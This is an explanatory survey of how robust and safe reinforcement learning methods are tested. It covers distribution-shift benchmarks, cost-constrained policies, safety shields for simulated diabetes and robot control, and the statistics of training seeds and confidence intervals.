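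The RRLS benchmark tests the objective quite directly. Each simulated robot has an uncertainty set that covers up to three masses or friction values. The tester lays an even grid over the set, runs the policy at every grid point, and reports the lowest and average scores. The main comparison used ten training seeds per method and five episodes per seed at each grid point. The scores below are averages over five robots, scaled so that 0 is the score of TD3, a plain algorithm trained at the standard values, and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that chooses the physical parameters.

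| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL, with an adversary that pushes the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case scores and domain randomization had the best average scores, as their objectives would suggest. RARL improved the worst case but did worse than plain TD3 on average, so protecting against bad conditions can reduce performance in ordinary ones. These differences are uncertain. On a task in which a humanoid stands up, the spread in worst-case scores was 3.3 for M2TD3 and 4.1 for domain randomization, on a scale where the difference between TD3 and M2TD3 is 1. Zouitine and colleagues say that such variance rules out statistical conclusions in many of the environments.

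Domain randomization and M2TD3 also train on the same set of conditions that the test grid covers, so they only have to interpolate, while TD3 has to extrapolate from a single setting. For the hopping robot, the listed range for torso mass is 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the standard mass of 3.53, so TD3 is never tested at the torso mass it trained on. The results show how much a method gains from training on a known set of conditions, but provide no evidence about conditions outside that set.

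*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider choice of tests, with more than 60 tasks and the option to disturb observations, actions or the environment. Its "in-training" evaluation applies the disturbance in both training and testing, while its "post-training" evaluation applies it only in testing, so only the latter creates a distribution shift. When Gu, Shi and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot, the scores of plain algorithms fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell fastest if training had not included it.

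Gu and colleagues tested the robust methods on changed environments only with the in-training protocol, so their tests don't measure what happens when the physics changes after training has ended. One of these methods, OMPO, is designed for changing dynamics, but its score still dropped significantly when gravity and wind varied during training.

### Twenty algorithms under 220 changes

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compares algorithms from a library of 17 robust and six standard ones, and mostly keeps the tested changes out of training. Zouitine and colleagues and Gu and colleagues each compared four robust algorithms.

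The main comparison covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. It includes online algorithms, which learn by acting in the simulator, and offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Each algorithm trains on the standard version of a task five times, each with a different seed. Each frozen policy then runs for 20 episodes in each changed setting, so an algorithm's score in one setting comes from 100 episodes but only five policies. There are 220 changed settings, half for online and half for offline algorithms, and each changes one factor.

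The settings have four levels of severity. For the three walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe multiplies one of them by 0.6 or 1.4. A score of 0 usually corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert or another strong reference.

On average, the robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones at every level, but their advantage fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. The gap can shrink even if robust training keeps the same relative advantage. For example, if scores of 60 and 50 both fell by half, the gap would go from 10 points to 5. Still, users can expect fewer extra points from robust training under large changes, when they most need the protection.

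Part of the advantage has nothing to do with robustness. Most robust algorithms are modifications of a standard one, and some start from a stronger base than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare each modified algorithm with its own base, where it has one. The brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals, found by resampling the training seeds:

| Type of robust algorithm | Gain over its own base | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
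|---|---|---|
| Online, with a changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, trained in varied or disturbed environments | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, with a changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, with altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, with a model that generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

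Comparing an algorithm with its base is the fairer test of a robustness technique, and the gains in that comparison are smaller in four of the five rows. The algorithms that generate possible futures have the largest advantage over the average standard algorithm, but their gain over their own base could be zero. Two of the five rows have only one algorithm in the middle column. Two of the online algorithms with a changed learning rule trained for about five million steps, while their base, PPO, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original publication on those algorithms used it, but longer training may account for some of the gain.

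For most of the algorithms, none of the 220 changes occur in training. Domain randomization is a partial exception. On the walking robots, the version built on the standard algorithm SAC varies gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10% in training, so the mildest level of change is exactly at the edge of its training range and the other three levels are outside it.

### Does a method work best on the shift it targets?

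Robust algorithms usually come with a claim about what they protect against, such as changed dynamics or faulty sensors. Chen and colleagues tested these claims on the hopping robot by applying 22 disturbances to online and offline algorithms separately. Among the online algorithms, domain randomization with SAC, which targets changed dynamics, did best under changed dynamics but also when actions arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts its observations, did best under corrupted observations but also under disturbed actions, which it does not target. The best offline algorithm varied with the kind of disturbance.

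The stated target is therefore some guide to how well these two online algorithms perform, but it is unreliable in general. The algorithm that did best under delays was not designed for them. All of these results come from one robot, and Chen and colleagues note that the ranking depends on the task and on the disturbance used to represent each kind of shift.

The tests also combined several disturbances, with ranges taken from published work on real robots. For the hopping robot, the combination included changes to friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and a delay of one or two control steps. The strongest online and offline algorithms both fell below half their normal score, a larger drop than any single kind of disturbance caused. Delay alone reduced the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects its balance too late. A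 policy that does well when one factor changes may therefore do badly when several change together.

The size of a change also does not predict its effect. Chen and colleagues tested a large model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. The strongest blur altered the image by 13% and reduced the model's performance to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. "Severe" levels of different factors are therefore not comparable.

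All these scores are averages over whole episodes. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends also tracking performance over time, which can reveal when a policy starts to fail after a change.

### High scores with excessive costs

In another part of RobustRLlib, a simulated robot arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. Pushing the arm's joints towards their limits incurs a cost, with a budget of 20 per episode. The researchers tested five PPO-based algorithms, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

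PPO with domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under changed conditions, but none of its episodes stayed within the cost budget. SPiDR, an algorithm that also uses domain randomization, had the same success rate and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. It trains with a cost limit and adds a penalty where its simulated versions of the physics predict different outcomes.

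Domain randomization with plain PPO has no cost limit in training, so the policy may strain the joints just as much in ordinary conditions. The 0% figure therefore does not show that the changed conditions made the policy unsafe. The comparison does show that robustness in one measure does not guarantee robustness in another, which is why papers on safe reinforcement learning measure cost separately. Even SPiDR exceeded the budget in about one episode in six.

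Chen and colleagues run the drawer test and a similar one with a walking humanoid in the simulator Isaac Lab. In both tests, they keep the tested shifts out of training for only some of the algorithms. Plain PPO and one other algorithm train only on the standard task, while domain randomization, SPiDR and an algorithm with an observation adversary train with some variation. The same test can therefore present conditions that are new to one policy but similar to those another trained on. If SPiDR beats plain PPO, part of the reason may be that it trained on similar conditions, so the result cannot show that it handles unforeseen changes better.

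Whether a test condition is out-of-distribution depends on the ranges each policy trained on, so each condition has to be checked separately. For the humanoid, Chen and colleagues place six test conditions inside a reference set of training ranges, 18 on its boundary and five beyond it. One of the five sets friction to 0.1, below the reference range of 0.2 to 1.1. An average over all these conditions would be a poor measure of extrapolation, and the humanoid's performance score sensibly uses only the five beyond the boundary.

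All 14 changed conditions in the drawer task fall outside the listed training ranges. For example, robot friction is 0.4 or 1.8, while the training range is 0.8 to 1.25, and the delay is three or four control steps instead of at most two. Policies trained with domain randomization therefore have to extrapolate, but only in one factor at a time, and only in factors that varied during training. SPiDR's result is evidence about the drawer task under these 14 changes, not about factors that training never varied or several large changes at once.

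## What do safe reinforcement learning papers test?

The robot arm in the drawer task had a cost budget as well as a goal. Most research on safe reinforcement learning sets up its problems this way, using a model called the constrained MDP. It adds a cost for each step and a cost limit *d* to an ordinary MDP. If J<sub>R</sub>(π) is the expected return of policy π and J<sub>C</sub>(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is

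max<sub>π</sub> J<sub>R</sub>(π) subject to J<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ d,

that is, to find the highest return among policies whose expected cost stays at or below the limit.

Papers add up the cost in different ways. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a plain sum over a fixed number of steps. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives later costs less weight in its definition, but reports unweighted costs when testing a policy. The difference can be large, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

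A common training method, PPO-Lag, turns the cost limit *d* into a penalty. It maximizes return minus λ times cost, and raises λ while the average cost in training exceeds *d*. This correction stops when training ends. The finished policy retains its learned behavior but has no mechanism for comparing its cost with the limit.

### A limit on the average

Suppose the limit on average cost per episode is 25, and a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it touches an obstacle. One policy touches obstacles for 24 time steps in every episode. Another touches none in 97% of episodes, but in the other 3% it gets stuck against an obstacle for 800 time steps. Both policies have an average cost of 24, so both satisfy the constraint.

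Rare, high-cost episodes also make the average hard to measure. If the second policy got stuck in 4% of episodes, its expected cost would be 32, above the limit of 25. A test of 128 episodes would still give an average below the limit about one time in four.

Averaging over contexts can hide failures in the same way. If a treatment policy has an expected cost of 10 for each of nine patients and 150 for a tenth, the average is 24, even though the tenth patient's expected cost is far above the limit.

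Tomilin and colleagues describe expected total cost as the most widely used constraint, though others are possible, such as a limit on the probability of a costly episode or on the cost of each step. Papers that constrain expected total cost could still report the share of episodes over the limit, as the drawer test did. That share is 0% for the first robot above and 3% for the second.

### New layouts from the same generator

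The best-known tests come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the later Safety-Gymnasium. In both, simulated robots cross arenas full of hazards, and some of the robots in Safety-Gymnasium have a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues adapted several of these tasks for CRAX, which runs on graphics processors at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks. In Goal, a robot travels to one randomly placed goal after another. In Pathway, a two-legged walker has to step between hazards with random gaps and sideways offsets. In Reach, a robot arm moves towards a randomly placed target. Tomilin and colleagues normally test each policy on the task and settings it trained on, so the positions may be new but come from the same generator as in training. In this respect the test resembles one on new Procgen levels, except that CRAX also has a safety cost.

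Tomilin and colleagues use ten training runs per algorithm and task in their main experiments, a number they chose after measuring how quickly extra runs narrow the confidence intervals. Each run lasts 500 million steps. The final policy then plays 128 episodes and counts as safe if its average cost is below 25. The summary results give all ten policies for an algorithm and task a single safety rating. If that rating is based on their mean cost, nine policies at 10 and one at 150 would pass, because their mean is 24.

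Each task has three difficulty levels, which makes 24 settings. PPO-Lag was safe in 23, but had the highest return of any safe algorithm in only two. P3O, which increases a penalty when the policy breaks the constraint, had the highest safe return in eight settings but exceeded the limit in seven others.

Some of the cost limits are easy to meet. At the easiest level, plain PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the limit on two of the eight tasks, Pathway and one in which a humanoid walks under a low ceiling. Staying within the limit on these tasks is no evidence that an algorithm handles constraints well. An unconstrained baseline is therefore as useful here as random play is for interpreting a generalization gap.

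### Why harder levels are not a shift test

CRAX's difficulty levels look like a ready-made test of changed conditions. These are four of the tasks:

| Task | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards the robot can pass through + solid hazards | 12 + 0 | 8 + 8 | 12 + 8 |
| Pathway | Largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| Height | Height limit for the humanoid's centre of mass | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m |
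| Velocity | Speed limit for the humanoid | 1.41 m/s | 1.06 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

In the main experiments, however, each policy was tested at the same level it was trained on. The scores therefore measure how well an algorithm learns at each level of difficulty, not how well a trained policy handles a change in conditions. PPO-Lag was safe on seven of the eight tasks at Level 1 and on all eight at Levels 2 and 3, but this doesn't show that a trained policy becomes safer as conditions get worse.

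In one experiment, the same agent trains on Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the training budget for each. The researchers then compare it with agents that trained only on Level 3. Training in stages helped on some tasks, including Pathway and Height. In a related experiment, training starts with plain PPO on Level 3 and continues there with a safe algorithm. On Reach, all but one of the methods then exceeded the cost limit. Neither experiment tests a policy on a level it has not trained on.

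A researcher could use CRAX to test distribution shift by training a policy on Level 1 and running it on Level 3 without further training. This would make sense for Goal, where the robot can detect the extra hazards, but less so for Velocity, where the dynamics stay the same and only the speed limit changes. A humanoid that learned to run at 1.4 m/s would break a limit of 0.71 m/s because its observations don't include the limit.

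CRAX also measures violations during training, which a final score leaves out. Tomilin and colleagues average, over the whole run, the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. On the humanoid's Velocity task, they tracked four algorithms that ended within the limit, three of which had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. These violations matter if the robot learns in the real world, but they do not show how the finished policy will behave on a different floor.

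Vignola and colleagues aim for safety from the first episode, so every policy the agent uses while learning must have an expected cost of at most *d*. Their algorithm samples many possible dynamics and looks for a policy that meets a slightly stricter limit under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, so a policy that is safe in every sample should be safe in reality. The proof assumes that the true dynamics stay the same and that some policy is safe under all the dynamics that prior knowledge allows. A heavier payload after learning could invalidate the guarantee, because by then the algorithm has narrowed its samples around the old dynamics.

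### One training patient and nine new ones

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests policies on simulated diabetes patients they were not trained on. Every five minutes, a policy can recommend insulin or carbohydrate. It receives sensor readings and recent doses and meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or rate of food absorption. The simulator blocks some dangerous recommendations, such as insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, so the patient has some protection even from a poor policy.

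The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one. It has ten virtual patients in each of three age groups. For each of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age group, Kwon and colleagues train eight safe algorithms on patient 1 and test them on patients 2 to 10 with no further training. They use three training seeds, so each algorithm produces 27 policies.

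They report two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average of 10 *f*(G)<sup>2</sup> over all glucose readings G, where

*f*(G) = 1.509 [ (ln G)<sup>1.084</sup> − 5.381 ].

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. It therefore rises faster on the low side, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. The table shows average results without any additional safety system:

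| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
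| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues consider control safe when time in range is above 80% and the risk index is below 5. Seven algorithms meet both standards on the training patient, but none meets either on new patients. A drop of ten percentage points in time in range means nearly two and a half more hours a day outside the target range.

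PCPO has the most favourable gap, since both of its measures improve slightly on new patients. It is also by far the worst controller, with glucose in range less than 40% of the time. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a failure of training, so there was little good control to lose. Among the other seven, CUP has the second-largest drop but the best time in range on new patients. (The seven differ by less than four points on new patients, and CUP's own results vary by 4.9 points across training seeds, so the table cannot rank them reliably.)

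The table reports clinical measures rather than the cost that the algorithms were trained to limit. That cost combines high glucose, low glucose and rapid changes, and its limit in training was 100. The clinical measures matter more to a patient, and Kwon and colleagues found that policies with lower costs tended to have lower risk. But a reader cannot tell from the table how often J<sub>C</sub> rose above *d*.

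### What the patient gap measures

Kwon and colleagues call the new patients out-of-distribution, which is correct if the declared training distribution contains only patient 1. But all ten patients in an age group come from the same simulated population, so the test also resembles training on one Procgen level and testing on others. On that interpretation, much of the gap between patient 1 and the new patients is overfitting to a single patient.

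If the policies overfitted, training on more patients should help, as training on more levels did in CoinRun. Kwon and colleagues argue that training on one patient stops the agent from memorizing a variety of patients and makes it learn general dynamics, but the results from generated games suggest the opposite. Training on one, three and nine patients, with a fixed group held out for testing, would help show whether more patients improve generalization.

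Patient 1 might also be easier to treat than the others. Each group has only one training patient, so the gap includes any such difference as well as the effect of unfamiliarity. PCPO's nearly equal scores weakly suggest that patient 1 is not much easier, though a controller that performs so badly may do poorly with any patient. A better check would be to train a separate policy on each of the other patients and test it on that same patient.

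Test length probably doesn't explain the difference between the columns. Tests on new patients last seven simulated days. The table doesn't give the test length for the training patient's scores, but an appendix describes these in-distribution results as seven-day results too. If they came from one-day tests instead, small errors that build up over a week could account for some of the gap. Both columns test policies over a longer period than the one-day episodes used in training.

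These scores are also averages over many patients. An average of 75% could mean that everyone is at 75%, or that most are at 80% and a few are at 40%. A safety claim would need the results for the worst-off patients.

Kwon and colleagues also tested imperfect compliance, which adding more patients would not cover. Their main tests assume that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts, but an additional experiment lowered compliance to 75% and 50%. Going from full to 50% compliance reduced time in range by two to three points for the seven competent algorithms without a shield. This is much less than the loss on new patients, though not following a recommendation can also help the patient when the recommendation is bad.

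### A shield and its guarantee

Kwon and colleagues try to improve glucose control in new patients by adding a shield, a program that checks a policy's actions while the policy is in use. The shield pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every possible meal size. A neural network that adapts to the patient's recent readings predicts glucose after each combination. The shield then makes an action less likely if predicted glucose is below 80 mg/dL or too high. When the current reading is below 60 mg/dL, it also makes rescue carbohydrates more likely and insulin less likely.

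The guarantee against low glucose depends on how far the prediction can be too high. Let G<sub>t</sub> be the true glucose after an action and Ĝ<sub>t</sub> the predicted glucose. The theorem requires

Pr( max<sub>t</sub> [ Ĝ<sub>t</sub> − G<sub>t</sub> ] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the maximum covers the whole prediction period. In words, the network must have a probability of at least 1 − α of never overestimating glucose by more than ε. If the shield permits only actions with predictions of at least 70 + ε, the true glucose stays at or above 70 with the same probability. The proof is simple arithmetic. With ε = 10, a prediction that never drops below 80 and is never more than 10 too high leaves the true value at 70 or more.

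It is hard to show that the condition holds for new patients. Kwon and colleagues chose the 10-point margin because it is about twice the network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main prediction test. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average absolute error was 13 for adults with type 1 diabetes and 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age. A margin of 10 looks too small for these groups, although the average error does not determine α, since some of the errors may be underestimates.

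The working shield also differs from the one in the theorem:

- It discourages actions without forbidding them. The smallest penalty in the main experiments divides an action's odds by about 150.
- It checks only some of the possible doses. Penalizing those makes the unchecked ones relatively more likely.
- It turns off the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. This band includes the 70 mg/dL limit that the theorem protects.

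Even with a perfect implementation, the guarantee covers only one action and one prediction period. A week contains 84 two-hour periods. If each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the week would be 57%.

The shield nevertheless improved control in most of the tests. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, it raised time in range by 14 points for both PPO-Lag, to 93%, and CPO, to 95%. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, but the eight changes they list average 4.5. The higher figure is roughly the average without CUP and PCPO, which both got slightly worse. In type 2 without a pump, the shield increased time in range for three algorithms but made their glucose levels less stable. PCPO's time in range stayed at or below 45% in all three types, because a shield that only adjusts a policy's choices can't help much when few of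 those choices are good.

One safety metric is not enough to evaluate a policy. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, a simpler shield with fixed rules cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and the overall risk index from 5.5 to 9.4. A paper that reported only low-glucose events would have made the shield look successful.

### Testing outside the training range

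Another kind of test changes the physics by a stated amount. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) use two Safety-Gymnasium robots on four tasks in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They multiply gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7 in every training episode. In the shifted test, each factor is either between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5. The lowest test factor is therefore half the lowest training factor, and the highest is about one and a half times the highest training factor.

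All five factors are therefore outside their training ranges in almost every test episode. This tests extrapolation more clearly than the patient test does, and is harder than changing a single factor. The Circle task, in which the robot follows a circular path, is a partial exception because it uses only high damping values, as low ones made the simulator unstable. In the other tasks, the researchers also add two hazards, so a rise in violations could come from the altered physics, the extra hazards or both.

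Each algorithm has three training seeds, and each policy runs for 100 test episodes. Setting the cost limit to zero removes the averaging problem, because costs cannot be negative and so an expected cost of zero requires practically every episode to be free of violations.

Adaptive shielding is not given the five factors, so it estimates their effect from recent movements and uses that estimate to predict where the robot will be after each of several possible actions. It then subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance to the nearest hazard and chooses among the actions that still look safe. If none do, it takes the least bad one. The margin depends on recent prediction errors and is meant to cover the true outcome 98% of the time, so it can grow when unfamiliar physics makes the predictions worse. The diabetes shield, by contrast, uses a fixed margin of 10 points.

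The theorem for this shield allows for moments when no action looks safe. If δ is the probability that a prediction misses by more than the margin, and *u* is the long-run share of steps with no action that looks safe, the share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + *u*(1 − δ).

With δ = 2% and *u* = 0, the bound is 2%. If the robot has no safe-looking action in 5% of steps (*u* = 5%), the bound rises to 6.9%. The theorem does not limit *u*, which may well increase in the shifted test because there are more hazards and the margin may be wider. The 98% coverage is also an assumption. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the system is still collecting the errors it needs to set the margin.

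None of the methods with listed violation rates reached the limit of zero during training. PPO-Lag broke the safety rule in 13.4% of time steps when the simpler robot, Point, performed the Circle task. Adding the shield and a training penalty for risky actions reduced this to 2.4%, with ten possible actions considered at each step. The combination had a lower rate than PPO-Lag alone in seven of the eight pairings of robot and task. In the eighth, where a car-like robot travels to goals, the rate rose from 3.4% to 3.8%.

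In the paper's plot of return against violation rate for the shifted tests, the combined method has high returns and few violations on all four tasks. CPO and a method called Saute also keep violations low but earn less, and the remaining algorithms vary widely. The competing algorithms had the advantage of receiving the true values of the five factors, while the shield had a predictor already trained on 1,000 recorded episodes. The comparison therefore supports the whole system, including that extra data, under this particular set of changes.

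Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated running robot that has 14 varying properties, such as friction and the lengths of its body segments. Training uses scaling factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and testing uses factors between 0.4 and 0.7 or between 1.3 and 1.6. Again, the shielded policy had a better balance of return and violations than its base algorithm, which received the properties' true values.

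A plot can show which method did better, but a user with a fixed safety requirement needs to know the violation rate. Given a rate like the one SPiDR reports for the drawer test, the user can decide whether the policy is safe enough under the tested conditions, regardless of how competing methods did.

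## How many training runs does a reliable result need?

Kwon and colleagues' diabetes tests used three training seeds per algorithm, while the main CRAX experiments used ten. Training is expensive, so researchers want to stop as soon as a result is reliable, but a few runs can agree or disagree by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a common algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and changed only the training seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which means that a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than two in 1,000 experiments if both groups came from the same distribution.

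A single split can't show how often two groups of runs will differ this much by chance. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those pairs will look very different. The example was still alarming because none of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds, so a new algorithm could have seemed better than an old one by luck alone.

### From five scores to an interval

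Suppose that five training runs of one algorithm produce policies with average returns of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The mean is 75. The standard deviation *s* measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, square the five distances from the mean, add them up (500), divide by one less than the number of runs (125) and take the square root (11.2). The standard error of the mean is

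SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of runs. Here it is 11.2 / √5 = 5. It estimates how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole five-run experiment many times. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that should capture the true value, here the mean over an unlimited number of training runs, in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed mean for large samples, but 2.78 for five runs, because five scores give only a rough idea of *s*. The resulting t-interval runs from 61.1 to 88.9 here. It assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

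The percentile bootstrap does without that assumption and uses the observed scores as a stand-in for all possible scores:

1. Draw five scores at random from the original five, putting each one back before the next draw. One such resample is 70, 70, 75, 90, 90.
2. Calculate its mean, which is 79.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000.
4. Sort the means and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

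With only five scores, there are 3,125 possible draws, so the interval can be computed exactly. It runs from 66 to 84, about a third narrower than the t-interval.

The narrower interval does not mean the estimate is more precise. A resample can never contain a score below 60 or above 90, even if further training runs would produce such scores. If one training run in ten fails completely, there is a 59% chance that five runs include no failure, in which case resampling cannot reveal the problem.

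With three runs, a "95%" percentile bootstrap interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, because one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest score three times, and the method cuts off only 2.5% at each end. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the mean, this happens a quarter of the time, so the real coverage is 75%. For five runs with normally distributed scores, coverage is roughly five in six. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that percentile intervals are too optimistic below about eight runs and prefers the t-interval there if its assumptions are reasonable.

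For a claim about an algorithm, each score in these calculations has to come from a separate training run. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements from the same run as independent. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, trains with five seeds per task and reports bootstrap intervals across seeds. Its significance test, however, compares matched pairs of episodes, with 10 to 50 episodes per seed. If the test treats each pair as independent, a low p-value is evidence of a difference between the trained policies, but much weaker evidence of a difference between the algorithms.

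### Missing a real difference

A comparison of two algorithms can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a declared difference between algorithms that are equally good, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. If both algorithms have standard deviation σ across runs and their true means differ by Δ, the number of runs each one needs is roughly

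*n* ≈ 16 (σ / Δ)²

for 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. With the standard deviation of 11.2 from the example above, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 20 runs per algorithm, and detecting 5 points takes about 80. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, applies the same arithmetic to its own measured variation. It arrives at 16 runs per method for a gain of five percentage points, 44 for three points and 99 for two.

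*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two versions of the algorithm DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network weights. After five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905. The difference was not significant under Welch's t-test, which compares the difference in means with its standard error and lets the two algorithms vary by different amounts. A one-sided test looks for an improvement in one direction only. If the true difference was as large as the observed one, such a test had a 51% chance of missing it with five runs each and a 19% chance with ten. A two-sided test with five runs each would miss it about two times in three. With ten runs each, Welch's t-test detected the difference (p = 0.0037).

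The required number of runs depends on an estimate of σ, and a small pilot study often gives one that is too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, each algorithm needs 17 runs, but an unlucky pilot of five runs would give an estimate of seven. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs than the formula gives.

They also measured how often the tests give false positives. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and tested whether the groups differed, so any significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found one about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. They rule out the bootstrap test below ten runs in their discussion of this experiment but below 20 in their conclusions, and they prefer Welch's test. A follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to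 Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares a wider set of tests by false positive rate and power.

Sharing seeds between algorithms often adds little statistical power. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives every variant of its method the same 50 training seeds and averages the 50 differences. This helps if a seed that is lucky for one variant tends to be lucky for another, because the luck then cancels out. But when Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were barely correlated, because graphics processors do not always perform calculations in the same order. A seed's score with one algorithm is therefore unlikely to predict its score with another.

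### Pooling scores from many games

Researchers often compare algorithms on a set of tasks, which provides more scores than a single task does. Agarwal and colleagues studied how much this helps. They took five algorithms designed to learn Atari games from two to three hours of play and trained each one 100 times on each of 26 games. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. The researchers then drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much a typical paper's result depended on luck.

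Researchers usually summarized results with the median. They scaled each game's scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player, averaged them over runs, and took the middle value across games. This median was very noisy and needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. Published scores had suggested that an algorithm called OTR was better than one called DER, but the larger data set suggested that the reverse may be true.

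A median over 26 games depends directly on only the middle two scores and makes little use of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, of which the middle 130 are averaged. A few extreme scores cannot distort the result, and it varies much less than the median from one set of runs to another.

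They compute the interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately and keeps the number of runs per game the same as in the original data. They checked coverage with 200 runs of DER, treating the result from all 200 as the truth and building intervals from small subsets. Intervals from three runs per game were too narrow. For scores combined over all 26 games, coverage came close to 95% with five to ten runs per game, because errors on separate games partly cancel. For the mean score on a single game, it took at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even 30 were too few.

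RobustRLlib's bootstrap intervals use five training seeds, but they also combine many tasks and changed settings, so they are probably more reliable than intervals from five seeds on one task. An interval that barely excludes zero, such as its 0.8 to 6.4 for offline algorithms with a changed learning rule, still deserves caution.

Extra runs don't help if a paper then selects among the results. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best few of their runs. The published score for CURL, one of the five Atari algorithms, was based on the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far above CURL's published result, although CURL's paper had presented CURL as the better algorithm.

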